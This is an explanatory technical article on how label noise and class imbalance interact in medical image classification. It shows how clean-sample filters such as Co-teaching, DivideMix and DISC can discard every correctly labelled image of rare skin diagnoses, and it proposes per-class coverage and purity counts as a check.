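With two classes, the ideal classifier predicts the rare diagnosis when its probability exceeds 0.5. Poyiadzi, Twomey and colleagues (2021), in *Hypothesis Testing for Class-Conditional Label Noise*, give the formula for the recorded probability when the two classes have different error rates. If a share a of the rare cases have the common label, and a share b of the common cases have the rare label, then:

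r(rare) = (1 − a − b) × t(rare) + b

If 30% of rare cases are recorded as common and no errors go the other way, the probability that an image is labeled rare is 0.7 × t(rare), where t(rare) is the true probability that it shows the rare condition. This is above 0.5 only when t(rare) is above 0.5/0.7, or about 0.71. Suppose 65 of 100 similar images truly show the rare condition. Only about 45 of the 100 will be labeled rare, so a classifier that has learned the recorded labels perfectly will classify all 100 as common, and more data with the same labeling errors won't correct this.

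| Share of rare cases recorded as common | True probability needed to predict the rare class |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.50 |
| 10% | 0.56 |
| 20% | 0.63 |
| 30% | 0.71 |
| 40% | 0.83 |
| 50% | never predicted |

Even with correct labels, a rare diagnosis needs stronger evidence to reach a high probability. If naevi outnumber dermatofibromas by 58 to 1, as in HAM10000, an image has to look 58 times more typical of a dermatofibroma than of a naevus before the two diagnoses are equally probable. Rare-to-common noise multiplies that requirement by 1/(1 − 2a), where a is the noise rate. At 30% noise the factor is 2.5, so the image must look about 145 times more typical of a dermatofibroma.

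The table below applies these formulas to the simulated classes of Cannings and colleagues, assuming an ideal classifier with unlimited data.

| Training labels | Recall, rare class | Recall, common class | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | 46% | 98% | 93.0% |
| 30% of each class wrong | 46% | 98% | 93.0% |
| 30% of rare cases recorded as common | 29% | 99% | 92.4% |
| 30% of common cases recorded as rare | 64% | 95% | 91.9% |

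In the third row, only 3% of all labels are wrong and accuracy falls by just over half a percentage point, but the classifier misses 71% of the rare cases instead of 54%.

This kind of damage is partly reversible. *Noisy Labels for Weakly Supervised Gamma Hadron Classification* (2021), a paper on classifying particles in astronomy, points out that noisy labels still rank the cases correctly and only make the cut-off wrong. A developer who knew that 30% of the rare cases had the common label could predict the rare class whenever the probability of a rare label exceeded 0.35. But this works only if every rare case is equally likely to have the wrong label.

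### Why networks learn small classes late

Real networks learn from limited data in many small steps, and at first the large classes determine most of those steps. For each image, cross-entropy pushes the recorded class's score up by 1 minus its current probability, and pushes every other class's score down by that class's current probability.

The training split of ISIC-2019 has 167 dermatofibromas among 17,731 images. In this example, every image is labelled correctly, and an untrained network gives each of the eight diagnoses a probability of about 1/8. The dermatofibromas push the dermatofibroma score up by 167 × 7/8, or about 146 in total, while the other 17,564 images push it down by 17,564 × 1/8, or about 2,196. The score therefore falls until the average probability of dermatofibroma is about 0.9%, its share of the dataset. At that point, the network has not yet learned what dermatofibromas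 look like.

*Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans* (2024) describes an early phase of training in which a network's output reflects how common each class is. For a simple network, the paper shows mathematically how this phase biases early predictions towards the majority class. In the experiments of *On the Impact of Class Imbalance on the Learning Dynamics* (2026), accuracy on the minority class's training images fell to 0% in the early epochs before it began to rise. *A Theoretical Analysis of the Learning Dynamics under Class Imbalance* (2022) links this kind of initial drop to the minority class's small contribution to the weight updates.

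Training also has fewer chances to bring the rare class's score back up. If each batch has 32 images drawn at random, about 74% of batches contain no dermatofibroma, and those batches can only lower the dermatofibroma score.

### Stopping early and training on

Later in training, a few images that the network fits poorly can outweigh many that it fits well. Suppose the network gives 1,000 correctly labelled naevi a probability of 0.99 for naevus. Each now pushes with a strength of only 0.01, or 10 in total. Fifty images whose recorded labels have a probability of 0.02 push with a strength of 0.98 each, or 49 in total. Priebe and colleagues quote a 2020 observation by Liu and colleagues that correctly labelled images dominate the early steps, but those with wrong labels soon dominate instead. The network then starts to memorise individual images.

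Like mislabelled images, correctly labelled images of a rare class are exceptions in the training data. A real dermatofibroma that the network misclassifies as a naevus can have the same loss as a naevus mislabelled as a dermatofibroma, and training on either image then pushes the dermatofibroma score up equally strongly.

A developer who stops training before the network memorises the wrong labels may therefore stop before it has learned the dermatofibromas. Training for longer lets the network learn them, but the network also memorises the mislabelled naevi and treats their features as signs of dermatofibroma. A few wrong labels have more effect on dermatofibromas, which have fewer than 200 correctly labelled images, than on naevi, which have thousands.

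Dermatofibromas mislabelled as naevi cause harm later in training. At first, the network classifies almost every image as a naevus, so its predictions match these wrong labels. Once it begins to recognise dermatofibromas, its predictions conflict with the labels, and training on these images lowers the dermatofibroma score again.

There may be no stopping point that suits both classes. If the developer chooses the epoch with the highest overall accuracy, dermatofibromas will hardly affect the choice because they make up only 1% of the images. This account combines research on class imbalance with research on wrong labels. It follows from how the loss works, but it is an inference about what happens when both problems occur together.

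### When extra weight goes to the wrong images

A common remedy for imbalance is to weight each image's loss in inverse proportion to the size of its recorded class, so that every class has the same total weight. If all the labels are correct, a dermatofibroma in the ISIC-2019 split counts 54 times as much as a naevus.

With 20% uniform noise, only 21% of the images labelled dermatofibroma in that split are dermatofibromas, so 79% of the weight meant for that class goes to images of other classes. A naevus mislabelled as a dermatofibroma counts about 12 times as much as a correctly labelled naevus. The real dermatofibromas are also boosted by a factor of only 12 instead of 54, because the wrong labels make their class look larger than it is.

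In an appendix to *CARE*, a method for data that are both noisy and imbalanced, Li, Ling and colleagues (2026) argue that class weighting magnifies label errors, because smaller classes get larger weights and also tend to have more wrong labels. They do not measure this effect separately. Their argument also has a gap, because the error rate they use is the miss rate, the share of truly rare cases recorded as something else. The weights depend on recorded labels, so the relevant figure is label purity, the share of images recorded as rare that really are. If errors only ever turn rare labels into common ones, every image still recorded as rare is correctly labelled, and the extra weight goes only to correct labels.

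With two classes and unlimited data, even low purity does no harm if training maximises balanced accuracy. *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise* (2013) cites a proof by Menon and colleagues that this gives the same classifier on the noisy labels as on the correct ones. Balanced accuracy gives both recorded classes equal total weight, so the classifier assigns each image to the recorded class it is more typical of. Each recorded class is a mixture of the two true classes. As long as the recorded rare class contains a higher proportion of true rare cases than the other, an image that is more typical of the rare condition will also be more typical of the recorded rare class.

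Giving a rare class more weight in training is most likely to backfire when the class has too few correctly labelled images to outweigh the mislabelled ones and the network memorises both. A developer should first check what share of the class's labels are correct.

### An experiment with rare-to-common noise

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Classifying Long-tailed and Label-noise Data via Disentangling and Unlearning*, tested noise that only changes labels from rarer classes to more common ones. They used CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, collections of small everyday photographs in 10 and 100 classes, and removed images until the largest class was ten times the size of the smallest. They then added noise in three steps.

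1. Set aside the largest class, whose labels all stay correct.
2. Draw a fixed share of the remaining images at random, from 10% to 40%.
3. Give each of these images the label of a randomly chosen class that is larger than its own.

A noise level of 40% therefore means that 40% of the images outside the largest class are mislabeled, which is less than 40% of the dataset. The smallest class loses about 40% of its images and gains none. On CIFAR-10, the imbalance ratio by recorded label rises from 10 to 25, which implies that the largest class grows by about half. The table gives the accuracy of a network trained with ordinary cross-entropy.

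| Noise level | CIFAR-10: recorded imbalance ratio | CIFAR-10: accuracy | CIFAR-100: recorded imbalance ratio | CIFAR-100: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12 | 75.5% | 15 | 48.3% |
| 20% | 15 | 72.4% | 20 | 46.6% |
| 30% | 20 | 65.8% | 30 | 41.5% |
| 40% | 25 | 59.4% | 40 | 34.6% |

The CIFAR test sets contain the same number of images from every class, so these accuracies are also balanced accuracies. The fall of 16 percentage points on CIFAR-10 is large, but the total loss of accuracy is unknown because the table has no result for training on correct labels.

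The results also don't show how much of the loss falls on the rare classes. On CIFAR-100 at 40% noise, the network reached 49% accuracy on the largest classes and 28% on the smallest. Imbalance alone would produce some of that difference, and again there is no result with correct labels for comparison. The group figures may also be unreliable, because another method in the same comparison has an overall accuracy higher than the accuracy of any of its three groups, which is impossible for an average.

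Chen and colleagues also tested methods designed for imbalance. One was logit adjustment, which changes the scores during training to favour classes with few recorded images. On CIFAR-10 it did worse than ordinary training at every noise level. The noise is probably not the cause, because the deficit shrank from 10 points at 10% noise to 5 points at 40%. Several of the other methods did better than ordinary training.

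The paper justifies this kind of noise by stating that doctors often misdiagnose rare diseases as common ones, such as pneumothorax as pneumonia, but it gives no measurements to support this. The claim is plausible for some conditions, but the original Kaggle DR grades had the opposite error and overcounted the rarest grade. The experiment shows what rare-to-common noise can do to a network, but not how often such noise occurs in hospitals.

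### Errors among look-alike tissues

Wrong labels in some classes can also affect a class whose own labels are all correct. Khanal, Hasan and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Investigating the impact of class-dependent label noise in medical image classification*, using CT images of 11 organs that are easy to tell apart and microscope images of 9 tissue types that look alike to an untrained eye. In each experiment, they kept the labels of one class correct and randomly swapped labels among the other classes, at rates from 0% to 100%.

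With the organs, recall for the clean class hardly changed. It did not drop for the left lung even when all the other labels were wrong, and it was nearly as stable for the bladder and heart. With the tissues, recall for the clean class varied widely between repeated runs and followed no clear pattern. For smooth muscle, it rose as the other labels got worse.

The suggested explanation is that noise in the other classes acted as a regulariser, keeping the network from fitting its training data too closely. The shift in the ideal decision is a simpler explanation. Suppose an image has a 40% chance of being smooth muscle and a 60% chance of being one other tissue. If half of the other tissue's labels are wrong, its recorded probability falls to 30%, and the remaining 30% is split among seven more tissues. Smooth muscle, still at 40%, is now the most probable label. Its recall would rise while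 its precision fell, but Khanal and colleagues report only recall, so their results cannot confirm this.

The same reasoning suggests that when two conditions look alike, the classifier will mistake some images of the one with less reliable labels for the other. A rare diagnosis would then be missed more often if its labels were less reliable than those of its common look-alike. The experiment did not test this, because it did not single out a rare class. The images were also only 28 pixels wide, and the researchers chose the best version of each network using correctly labelled images, which limits the damage from noise.

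### Where the errors fall

The effect of label errors also depends on which images have the wrong labels. Oyen, Hengartner and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution*, trained a small network on artificial data with up to ten classes. With uniform noise and ten classes, their theory predicts that accuracy collapses at an error rate of around 90%. When all the errors in a class went to one other class, accuracy collapsed at 50%. When the errors fell mainly on the clearest examples, those farthest from any boundary between classes, accuracy dropped substantially at overall error rates of 10% and 20%.

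A low overall rate of wrong labels can still lead a classifier to miss rare diagnoses, because the ideal decision for an image depends on the labels of similar images. If most images of one kind have the same wrong label, the classifier will learn that label for them, however accurate the rest of the dataset is. Labelling software can easily produce such errors, as it did with the emphysema labels in ChestX-ray14.

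### Wrong labels that help a rare class

Mislabelling common cases as rare should make a classifier find more rare cases, because the opposite error makes it miss them. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) turned this idea into a training method in *Learning Imbalanced Data with Beneficial Label Noise*. They proved that, with two classes, relabelling a share b of the common cases near the boundary as rare multiplies the evidence needed to predict the rare class by 1 − 2b. Rare-to-common noise at the same rate divides it by 1 − 2b. The last row of the earlier table shows the effect at a 30% rate.

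The method uses a network to estimate how much each majority image resembles each minority class, and only images with unusually high estimates can be relabeled. For photographs, the researchers started relabeling at epoch 80 of 100, when the network had largely learned its visual features from the original labels.

They tested this on a version of CIFAR-10 with 5,000 aeroplanes, 83 ships and 50 lorries, using a network whose training already favoured small classes. The method changed just over 90 labels, nearly all from aeroplane to ship or lorry. On the test images, the network correctly identified 204 more images from the three smallest classes and 16 fewer from the four largest. Recall for lorries rose from 69% to 79% even though half of the 100 training images now labelled as lorries showed something else, so low purity in a rare class is not always harmful.

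Changing the same number of labels at random would have had almost no effect. The 87 relabelled aeroplanes are only 1.7% of their class, and by the formula, relabelling a random 1.7% would reduce the evidence needed by about 3%. The method works because it changes labels where the two classes overlap. In tests on synthetic data, however, a small neural network performed worse than with no relabelling when the researchers allowed too many label changes. In a hospital, the extra recall would also come with more false alarms, and these results come from everyday photographs.

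Where rare-to-common errors fall can make them worse in the same way. Suppose 20% of dermatofibromas are recorded as naevi. If the errors are spread evenly, the ideal classifier predicts dermatofibroma only when its probability is at least 0.63. If the errors all fall on the quarter of dermatofibromas that look most like naevi, the error rate in that group is 80%, and the classifier will classify every one of them as a naevus.

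## How filters for wrong labels throw out rare classes

Clean-sample selection is meant to remove wrong labels before the network memorises them, using the network's own loss or confidence on each label. Because networks learn small classes late, a filter that starts early can discard correct labels in those classes.

### Co-teaching

Han, Yao and colleagues (2018), in *Co-teaching*, start from the observation that networks learn patterns shared by many images before they memorise individual exceptions. Early in training, a wrong label should therefore have a higher loss than a correct one. Their method is the standard form of small-loss selection:

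1. Start two networks with the same design but different random weights, and give both the same batch of, say, 128 images.
2. Have each network compute the loss of every image in the batch and rank the images from lowest to highest.
3. Have each network select the images with the lowest losses. The selected share starts at 100% and falls in equal steps over the first ten epochs to 1 minus the noise rate. With 50% wrong labels, each network ends up selecting 64 of the 128 images.
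4. Update each network's weights using only the images that the other network selected.

The exchange in step 4 is meant to stop a network from reinforcing its own mistakes. If one network has begun to memorise a wrong label, the label may still have a high loss in the other. A discarded image stays in the dataset and can be selected again in a later epoch if its loss falls.

Han and colleagues assume that the developer knows the noise rate or can estimate it. Their method uses one rate for the whole dataset and fills the same 64 places with images from all classes. The share of wrong labels can differ greatly between classes. In the ISIC-2019 example with 50% uniform noise, a perfect filter would discard 94% of the images labelled dermatofibroma but only 12% of those labelled naevus. A high discard rate for a rare class is therefore evidence of a fault only if the discarded images include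 the correctly labelled ones.

### DivideMix

*DivideMix* (Li, Socher and Hoi, 2020) uses the losses to determine how many images to discard. Two networks first train on all the images for a warm-up period (10 epochs on CIFAR-10). The algorithm then computes the loss of every training image and fits two overlapping bell curves to the losses, one for low losses and one for high losses. It treats the probability that an image's loss belongs to the low curve as the probability that its label is correct. If this probability is at least 0.5, the image keeps its label. As in Co-teaching, each network trains on the other's selection.

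The algorithm fits one pair of curves to all the classes together. Suppose that the low curve covers 80% of the images, with a mean loss of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.4, and that the high curve has a mean of 2.5 and a standard deviation of 0.7. An image is then equally likely to belong to either curve at a loss of about 1.4, where the network assigns the recorded label a probability of about 25%. If the network assigns the correct label of a dermatofibroma image a probability of only 10%, the loss is 2.3, so the algorithm rejects the label.

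DivideMix still trains on the rejected images, but it replaces their labels with the two networks' average prediction. If both networks classify the dermatofibroma as a naevus, the image becomes a training example of a naevus. This could do more harm than discarding the image.

The method also includes a term that pushes the average prediction towards using all classes equally. This term might keep a rare class from disappearing, but it does not identify which images belong to that class.

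### DISC

Li, Han and colleagues (2023), in *DISC*, reject both a single threshold and a separate threshold for each class, and give every image its own. The network sees two altered versions of each image, one changed slightly and one strongly. For each version, the threshold is a running average of the highest probability that the network has given to any diagnosis:

new threshold = λ × old threshold + (1 − λ) × highest probability in this epoch

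The threshold starts at zero, and λ controls how slowly it changes. An image counts as clean if the probability of its recorded label exceeds the threshold in both versions. If the probability exceeds the threshold in only one version, the image goes into a "hard" set, which the network trains on with a more noise-tolerant loss. If it exceeds the threshold in neither, DISC can relabel the image when the network is very confident of a diagnosis.

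Although there is no common threshold, the rule still works against a class that the network rarely predicts. Suppose that λ is 0.9 and that in every epoch the network gives an image of a dermatofibroma a probability of 0.70 for naevus and 0.10 for dermatofibroma. The threshold is 0.07 after one epoch, 0.13 after two and 0.46 after ten. The correct label passes in the first epoch and fails from the second, because the network's confidence in the wrong diagnosis has raised the threshold. For a correctly labelled naevus, the recorded label usually has the highest probability, so it passes as long as the network's confidence keeps rising.

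Li and colleagues write that their thresholds lessen the problem of imbalance to some extent, but that extreme imbalance "remains a big challenge".

### A ranking by class

It is easiest to see how class size affects the loss in a network that has learned only how often each label occurs. The network gives every image the same probabilities, so an image's loss depends only on its recorded label. The table shows the result for the ISIC-2019 training split of 17,731 images with 50% uniform noise. The last column shows what would happen if Co-teaching kept the half of the images with the lowest losses.

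| Recorded label | Images with this label | Correct labels | Loss | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naevus | 5,129 | 4,507 | 1.24 | all |
| Melanoma | 2,623 | 1,583 | 1.91 | all |
| Basal cell carcinoma | 2,263 | 1,163 | 2.06 | about half |
| Benign keratosis | 2,054 | 918 | 2.16 | none |
| Actinic keratosis | 1,527 | 303 | 2.45 | none |
| Squamous cell carcinoma | 1,455 | 220 | 2.50 | none |
| Vascular lesion | 1,342 | 89 | 2.58 | none |
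| Dermatofibroma | 1,339 | 84 | 2.58 | none |

About 29% of the images are labelled naevus, so each of them has a loss of −ln 0.29, or 1.24. Dermatofibroma labels make up 7.5%, which gives a loss of 2.58. These losses are the same whether the label is right or wrong. The ranking therefore sorts the images by label, and the filter discards all 84 correctly labelled dermatofibromas while keeping 622 images wrongly labelled as naevi. About 30 real dermatofibromas remain in training, but all are labelled as a more common diagnosis.

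About 75% of the kept labels are correct, compared with 50% in the whole training split, even though the network has not used the content of any image. The share rises because uniform noise leaves common labels more reliable than rare ones. A higher share of correct labels is therefore weak evidence that a filter can tell correct labels from wrong ones.

In a balanced dataset with uniform noise, the same network would give every label an equal loss, which is ln 10, or 2.30, for ten classes, as in CIFAR-10. The ranking would be arbitrary at first, and any later differences would have to come from the images. Han and colleagues tested Co-teaching on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a set of handwritten digits, none of which has a rare class.

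### How a discarded class stays discarded

A real network soon learns more than label frequencies, but the filter can prevent it from learning the rare class. Once the filter discards the images labelled dermatofibroma, no remaining image trains the network to predict that class. The predicted probability of dermatofibroma falls, the loss on those images rises, and the filter discards them again in the next epoch.

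In the ISIC-2019 example, naevi make up 58% of the labels that survive the first selection. A network that learned only these new frequencies would give a naevus label a loss of 0.55. If the probability of dermatofibroma fell to 1%, a dermatofibroma label would have a loss of 4.6. The gap between the two losses would grow from about 1.3 to about 4, even though the network had learned nothing about how either condition looks.

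Training two networks that exchange selected examples does not solve this problem. The exchange helps when the networks make different mistakes, but both learn from the same label frequencies and are likely to discard examples from the same rare classes.

Co-teaching starts discarding images gradually, which gives the network some time to learn the rare classes. At 50% noise, the discarded share grows by five percentage points per epoch. Dermatofibromas and vascular lesions together make up 15% of the recorded labels and would come last in a ranking by label frequency, so the filter could remove both classes after about three epochs. Their correctly labelled images would stay in training only if the network learned to recognise them before then, or if features learned from other classes also lowered their losses.

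Khanal and colleagues used a network pretrained on everyday photographs, so it probably soon stopped relying on label frequencies alone. Co-teaching still selected no correctly labelled dermatofibromas. The loop would produce this result, but Khanal and colleagues reported only the final selection, not how the losses changed, so other causes are possible.

Experiments on everyday photographs give more direct evidence about losses. In *Learning with Imbalanced Noisy Data by Preventing Bias in Sample Selection*, Liu, Sheng and colleagues (2024) made CIFAR-100 imbalanced, with a ratio of 20, and gave 40% of the images wrong labels. Some correctly labelled images from small classes had higher losses than some mislabelled images from large ones, so no single cut-off could have separated the correct labels from the wrong ones. Liu and colleagues attribute the higher losses to the network not having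 learned the small classes well enough.

### The design of LNMBench

Ma and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence from medical images. In December 2025 they released LNMBench, which compares ten methods for noisy labels with ordinary cross-entropy training. The methods fall into four groups:

- T-Revision and VolMinNet estimate a flip table.
- SCE changes the loss, and CDR restricts updates to the weights that seem to be fitting wrong labels.
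- Co-teaching, Co-teaching+, CoDis and JoCoR select images using two networks.
- DivideMix and DISC select images and also make use of those they reject.

The benchmark has seven datasets. PathMNIST, which contains 107,180 images of bowel tissue in nine classes, is nearly balanced. DermaMNIST (skin lesions), BloodMNIST (blood cells) and OrganCMNIST (CT images of organs) are imbalanced. Ma and colleagues treated the labels of these four datasets as correct and added noise at rates of 20%, 50% and 90%. They used uniform and image-dependent noise on PathMNIST, but only image-dependent noise on the imbalanced datasets. The other three datasets, DRTiD, Kaggle DR+ and CheXpert, have the third pattern, errors that people or software made when labelling the images.

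Ma and colleagues used a ResNet-50 for every method and ran each experiment with three random seeds. They added the noise to the first four datasets themselves, so they knew which labels were wrong and could track, for each class, how many correct labels a filter kept and how many wrong ones it let through.

### What the filters discarded on DermaMNIST

DermaMNIST is a version of HAM10000 with about 7,000 training images. At 20% image-dependent noise, Co-teaching and DISC had lower overall accuracy than ordinary training. To find out why, Ma and colleagues examined the labels each method selected.

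Ma and colleagues identify the classes only by number, but they describe class 5 as the majority class. A dataset page, *DermaMNIST*, numbers the diagnoses from 0 to 6 and lists naevus, the most common, as class 5, so their numbering must also start at 0. The table combines their findings with the class sizes in HAM10000. Its losses are calculated from the correct labels, for a network that has learned only how common each diagnosis is.

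| Class | Diagnosis | Images in HAM10000 | Loss from frequency alone | Co-teaching: correct labels | DISC: correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Naevus | 6,705 | 0.40 | kept nearly all | kept nearly all |
| 4 | Melanoma | 1,113 | 2.20 | kept most | kept fewer over time |
| 2 | Benign keratosis | 1,099 | 2.21 | kept most | kept fewer over time |
| 1 | Basal cell carcinoma | 514 | 2.97 | kept most | kept fewer over time |
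| 0 | Actinic keratosis | 327 | 3.42 | kept most | kept fewer over time |
| 6 | Vascular lesion | 142 | 4.26 | dropped all early | kept fewer over time |
| 3 | Dermatofibroma | 115 | 4.47 | dropped all early | dropped all early |

Co-teaching dropped every correctly labelled image of the two smallest classes early in training, and the finished network recognised no test images of either class. Together the two classes make up 2.6% of HAM10000, and the filter discards 20% of the images, so it can remove both classes and still have most of its quota left for other images.

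Correctly labelled naevi tended to have much lower losses than the mislabelled images in the dataset. In the smaller classes, some correctly labelled images had higher losses than mislabelled ones. Correctly labelled dermatofibromas and vascular lesions had higher losses than most mislabelled images. A filter that removes the images with the highest losses would therefore discard these two classes before removing most of the mislabelled images.

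For the four middle classes, by contrast, Co-teaching kept most of the correct labels but also let through many wrong ones, which hurt its accuracy on these classes. Even on naevi it did only about as well as ordinary training, because it selected many mislabelled images with low losses, including some naevi labelled as something else.

DISC completely dropped only one class, dermatofibroma. In the other minority classes, most of the labels it selected were correct, but it selected fewer correct ones as training went on. Ma and colleagues think the network fitted wrong labels early, which lowered its confidence in the correct ones. DISC had the highest accuracy on naevi because it also relabelled many of the naevi it had rejected, so nearly all naevi ended up with the correct label. Relabelling depends on the network's predictions, so it is likely to help most with diagnoses the network already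 recognises.

The way the noise was simulated may affect the result. Ma and colleagues chose the wrong labels using a network trained on the test set, which has about 2,000 images, probably including only about 23 dermatofibromas. A network trained on so few dermatofibromas would rarely label a naevus as one, so most of the dermatofibroma labels were probably correct. If so, Co-teaching discarded a small class with fairly reliable labels. In the ISIC-2019 example, by contrast, nearly all the dermatofibroma labels were wrong.

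DermaMNIST's training and test sets also overlap. Abhishek, Jain and Hamarneh (2024), in *Investigating the Quality of DermaMNIST and Fitzpatrick17k Dermatological Image Datasets*, found 641 lesions with images in both sets. This should make the test easier, since a network can recognise a lesion it has already seen. The overlap therefore cannot explain why the network missed every dermatofibroma and vascular lesion.

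### Why some small classes survive

Class size does not fully explain which classes the filters discard. On DermaMNIST, Co-teaching kept most of the correctly labelled basal cell carcinomas and actinic keratoses. If it had ranked labels by frequency alone, the 80% that it kept would have consisted of naevi, melanomas and a few benign keratoses. The network must therefore have learned something about how these two rarer classes look before the filter could remove them.

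Visual distinctness plausibly explains part of the difference. Vascular lesions are often red or purple, which should make them easier to recognise than dermatofibromas. DISC kept some of the vascular lesions and none of the dermatofibromas, although the two classes are almost the same size. Khanal and colleagues saw a similar difference on ISIC-2019 when they added a second selection criterion to Co-teaching. The modified filter found 57% of the correctly labelled vascular lesions but only 10% of the dermatofibromas. It found 37% of the squamous cell carcinomas, even though that class has more than twice as many images as the vascular lesions.

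None of these experiments measured distinctness separately from class size. Ordinary Co-teaching also dropped all the vascular lesions in DermaMNIST, so a distinctive appearance does not guarantee that the filter will keep a class. A better test would train on the same number of images from each class and compare how quickly the loss on correctly labeled images falls.

Imbalance does not always make selection fail. BloodMNIST and OrganCMNIST are also imbalanced, but at 20% noise Co-teaching had slightly higher overall accuracy than ordinary training on both. It could still have hurt a small class, since overall accuracy can hide that, but it did not fail broadly as it did on DermaMNIST.

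On the nearly balanced PathMNIST, small-loss selection worked well even with 50% image-dependent noise. Most correct labels had lower losses than the wrong ones, and Co-teaching kept nearly all the correct labels while removing most of the wrong ones. DivideMix and DISC kept more wrong labels but still reached good accuracy. At 90% noise, the network quickly memorised wrong labels, so their losses also became small and Co-teaching could no longer identify the correct ones.

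Besides being more balanced than DermaMNIST, PathMNIST has nearly 13 times as many training images, and they show tissue instead of skin. Ma and colleagues therefore also made an imbalanced version of PathMNIST. On this version, Co-teaching and DISC had higher overall accuracy than ordinary training but did worse on the minority classes.

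## Counting the rare-class images that survive the filter

A filter can remove every image of a rare diagnosis while barely changing overall accuracy or the overall share of correct labels. To detect this, a developer has to count the selected images in each class. Researchers who corrupt the labels themselves only need to log which images the filter selects, but in a hospital dataset, experts have to supply part of the count.

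### Minority share, coverage and purity

Minority share is the share of the selected images that belong to minority classes, judged by their true labels:

minority share = selected images that truly belong to minority classes / all selected images

Coverage measures how much of a class is left after filtering:

coverage of c = selected images of c with a correct label / all images of c with a correct label

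Selection purity is label purity calculated within the selection:

selection purity of c = selected images of c with a correct label / all selected images recorded as c

Ma and colleagues report coverage and selection purity in LNMBench under the names "coverage ratio" and "clean ratio".

The table compares four ways of selecting 8,866 images from the ISIC-2019 training split with 50% uniform label noise. The split has about 8,866 correct labels, including 84 for dermatofibroma, 89 for vascular lesion and 220 for squamous cell carcinoma. Minority share is the combined share of those three diagnoses.

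| Selection | Correct labels overall | Minority share | Dermatofibroma coverage | Dermatofibroma purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect filter | 100% | 4.4% | 100% | 100% |
| Same, but with 84 naevi recorded as melanomas in place of the dermatofibromas | 99% | 3.5% | 0% | none kept |
| Half of all images, drawn at random | 50% | 4.4% | 50% | 6% |
| Images with the most frequent recorded labels | 75% | 1.6% | 0% | none kept |

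A selection can be 99% correct and still contain no dermatofibromas, because even a perfect filter would keep only 84 of them, or 0.9% of the selection. Pooling the three rare diagnoses hides this loss, because their combined share falls by less than one percentage point.

Minority share also doesn't depend on whether the labels are correct. A random half of the images has the same minority share as the perfect selection, although half of its labels are wrong. Keeping only images with the most common recorded labels removes every image labelled as one of the three rare diagnoses, but the minority share is still 1.6%. This is because about 140 images of rare conditions are labelled as naevi, melanomas or basal cell carcinomas, and they train the network to miss the rare conditions.

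High coverage does not show that the filter removes wrong labels, because a filter that keeps every image has 100% coverage of every class. Coverage also counts images rather than lesions. Twelve selected dermatofibroma images might show only four lesions, so the lesions are worth counting as well.

Purity is calculated only from the images that the filter keeps. If the filter keeps a single dermatofibroma label and that label is correct, purity is 100% and coverage is about 1%. If it keeps none, purity is zero divided by zero, which a paper should report as undefined, because a purity of 0% means that the filter kept some dermatofibroma labels and all of them were wrong.

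Minority share is more informative when a developer calculates it for each rare class, counts only correctly labelled images, and compares the result with the class's share of all correctly labelled images. For dermatofibroma, that benchmark is 0.9%. The class makes up 7.5% of the recorded labels, but most of its labels are wrong, so using 7.5% as the benchmark would make a perfect filter appear to have removed nearly 90% of the class.

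This comparison shows whether the filter discarded a larger share of a rare class than of the others, which coverage alone does not show. Suppose a strict filter keeps only 4,433 images, all correctly labelled, and 42 of them are dermatofibromas. Coverage is 50%, but dermatofibroma still makes up 0.9% of the selection, so the filter has discarded correct labels from this class at the same rate as from the rest. If none of the 4,433 images were dermatofibromas, the class's coverage and its share of the selection would both be zero.

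### The selection experiment of Khanal and colleagues

Khanal and colleagues used this training split with the same 50% uniform noise. They left the labels of the 2,533 validation images and 5,067 test images unchanged. They used a ResNet18, a fairly small standard network, and ran each method with three random seeds.

At its full discard rate, Co-teaching selected 128 of the 256 images in each batch. After ten warm-up epochs, the modified version used about a fifth of those 128 places for the images whose gradients in the network varied least from epoch to epoch, even if their losses were high.

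At the end of training, Khanal and colleagues combined the selections from all the batches and used them to train a new network with ordinary cross-entropy. They report in the paper's supplement that this worked better than continuing with the network that had made the selection. Because the new network sees only the selected images, it cannot learn a class that the filter has removed unless experts later relabel some of the discarded images.

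The table gives the published results for three rare diagnoses, as means and standard deviations over the three runs.

| Diagnosis | Co-teaching: recall | Co-teaching: "Guess %" | With variance of gradients: recall | With variance of gradients: "Guess %" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dermatofibroma | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 0.10 ± 0.09 | 20.00 ± 17.33 |
| Vascular lesion | 0.39 ± 0.34 | 50.73 ± 43.94 | 0.57 ± 0.00 | 80.44 ± 3.92 |
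| Squamous cell carcinoma | 0.26 ± 0.22 | 36.11 ± 31.30 | 0.37 ± 0.02 | 52.38 ± 2.06 |

The modified filter has the higher mean in every row, but it is unclear what the columns measure. The standard deviations also suggest that much of the improvement comes from a single run.

### What "Guess %" could mean

The reported values cannot be minority shares, although the caption defines the measure as "the proportion of samples identified as clean that belong to underrepresented classes". The three values for the modified filter add up to about 153%, but shares of one selection cannot total more than 100%. The 80% reported for vascular lesions is also impossible on its own, because the training split contains only about 177 of them, which could make up at most 2% of the roughly 8,866 selected images.

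The July 2024 preprint by Khanal and colleagues has the same caption, so the wording was not a late editing mistake. In their reply to reviewers, they call the figures "correct guess percentages", which suggests they calculated the percentages within each class.

The recall column is ambiguous too, because neither the caption nor the text states whether it refers to the training images that the filter selected or to the test images. Both readings give plausible numbers. If recall means coverage of the training images, "Guess %" is probably selection purity. The modified filter would then have kept about 63 of the 1,342 images labelled as vascular lesions, and about 50 of those 63 labels would be correct. If recall refers to the test set, "Guess %" could be precision. The network would then have classified about 36 test images as vascular lesions, including about 29 of the 51 actual vascular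 lesions in the test set.

The two columns seem more likely to be coverage and purity than test scores, because the paper discusses the table as evidence about identifying clean samples and cites dermatofibroma as a class that Co-teaching overlooks when identifying them. The claim that Co-teaching kept no correctly labelled dermatofibromas depends on this reading. If the columns are test scores, the table shows that the trained network recognised no dermatofibromas, which could happen even if the filter had kept some. The paper links to its code, and the lines that calculate the two columns would show which reading is correct.

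Ma and colleagues define coverage explicitly and plot it for each class, so their DermaMNIST results do not have this problem. This makes them the stronger evidence that Co-teaching can discard every correctly labelled dermatofibroma image.

### Signs of one failed run in three

Several of the standard deviations are nearly as large as the means. For the three "Guess %" values with a large spread, the ratio of standard deviation to mean is between 0.866 and 0.867. The matching recall values are consistent with the same ratio, allowing for rounding.

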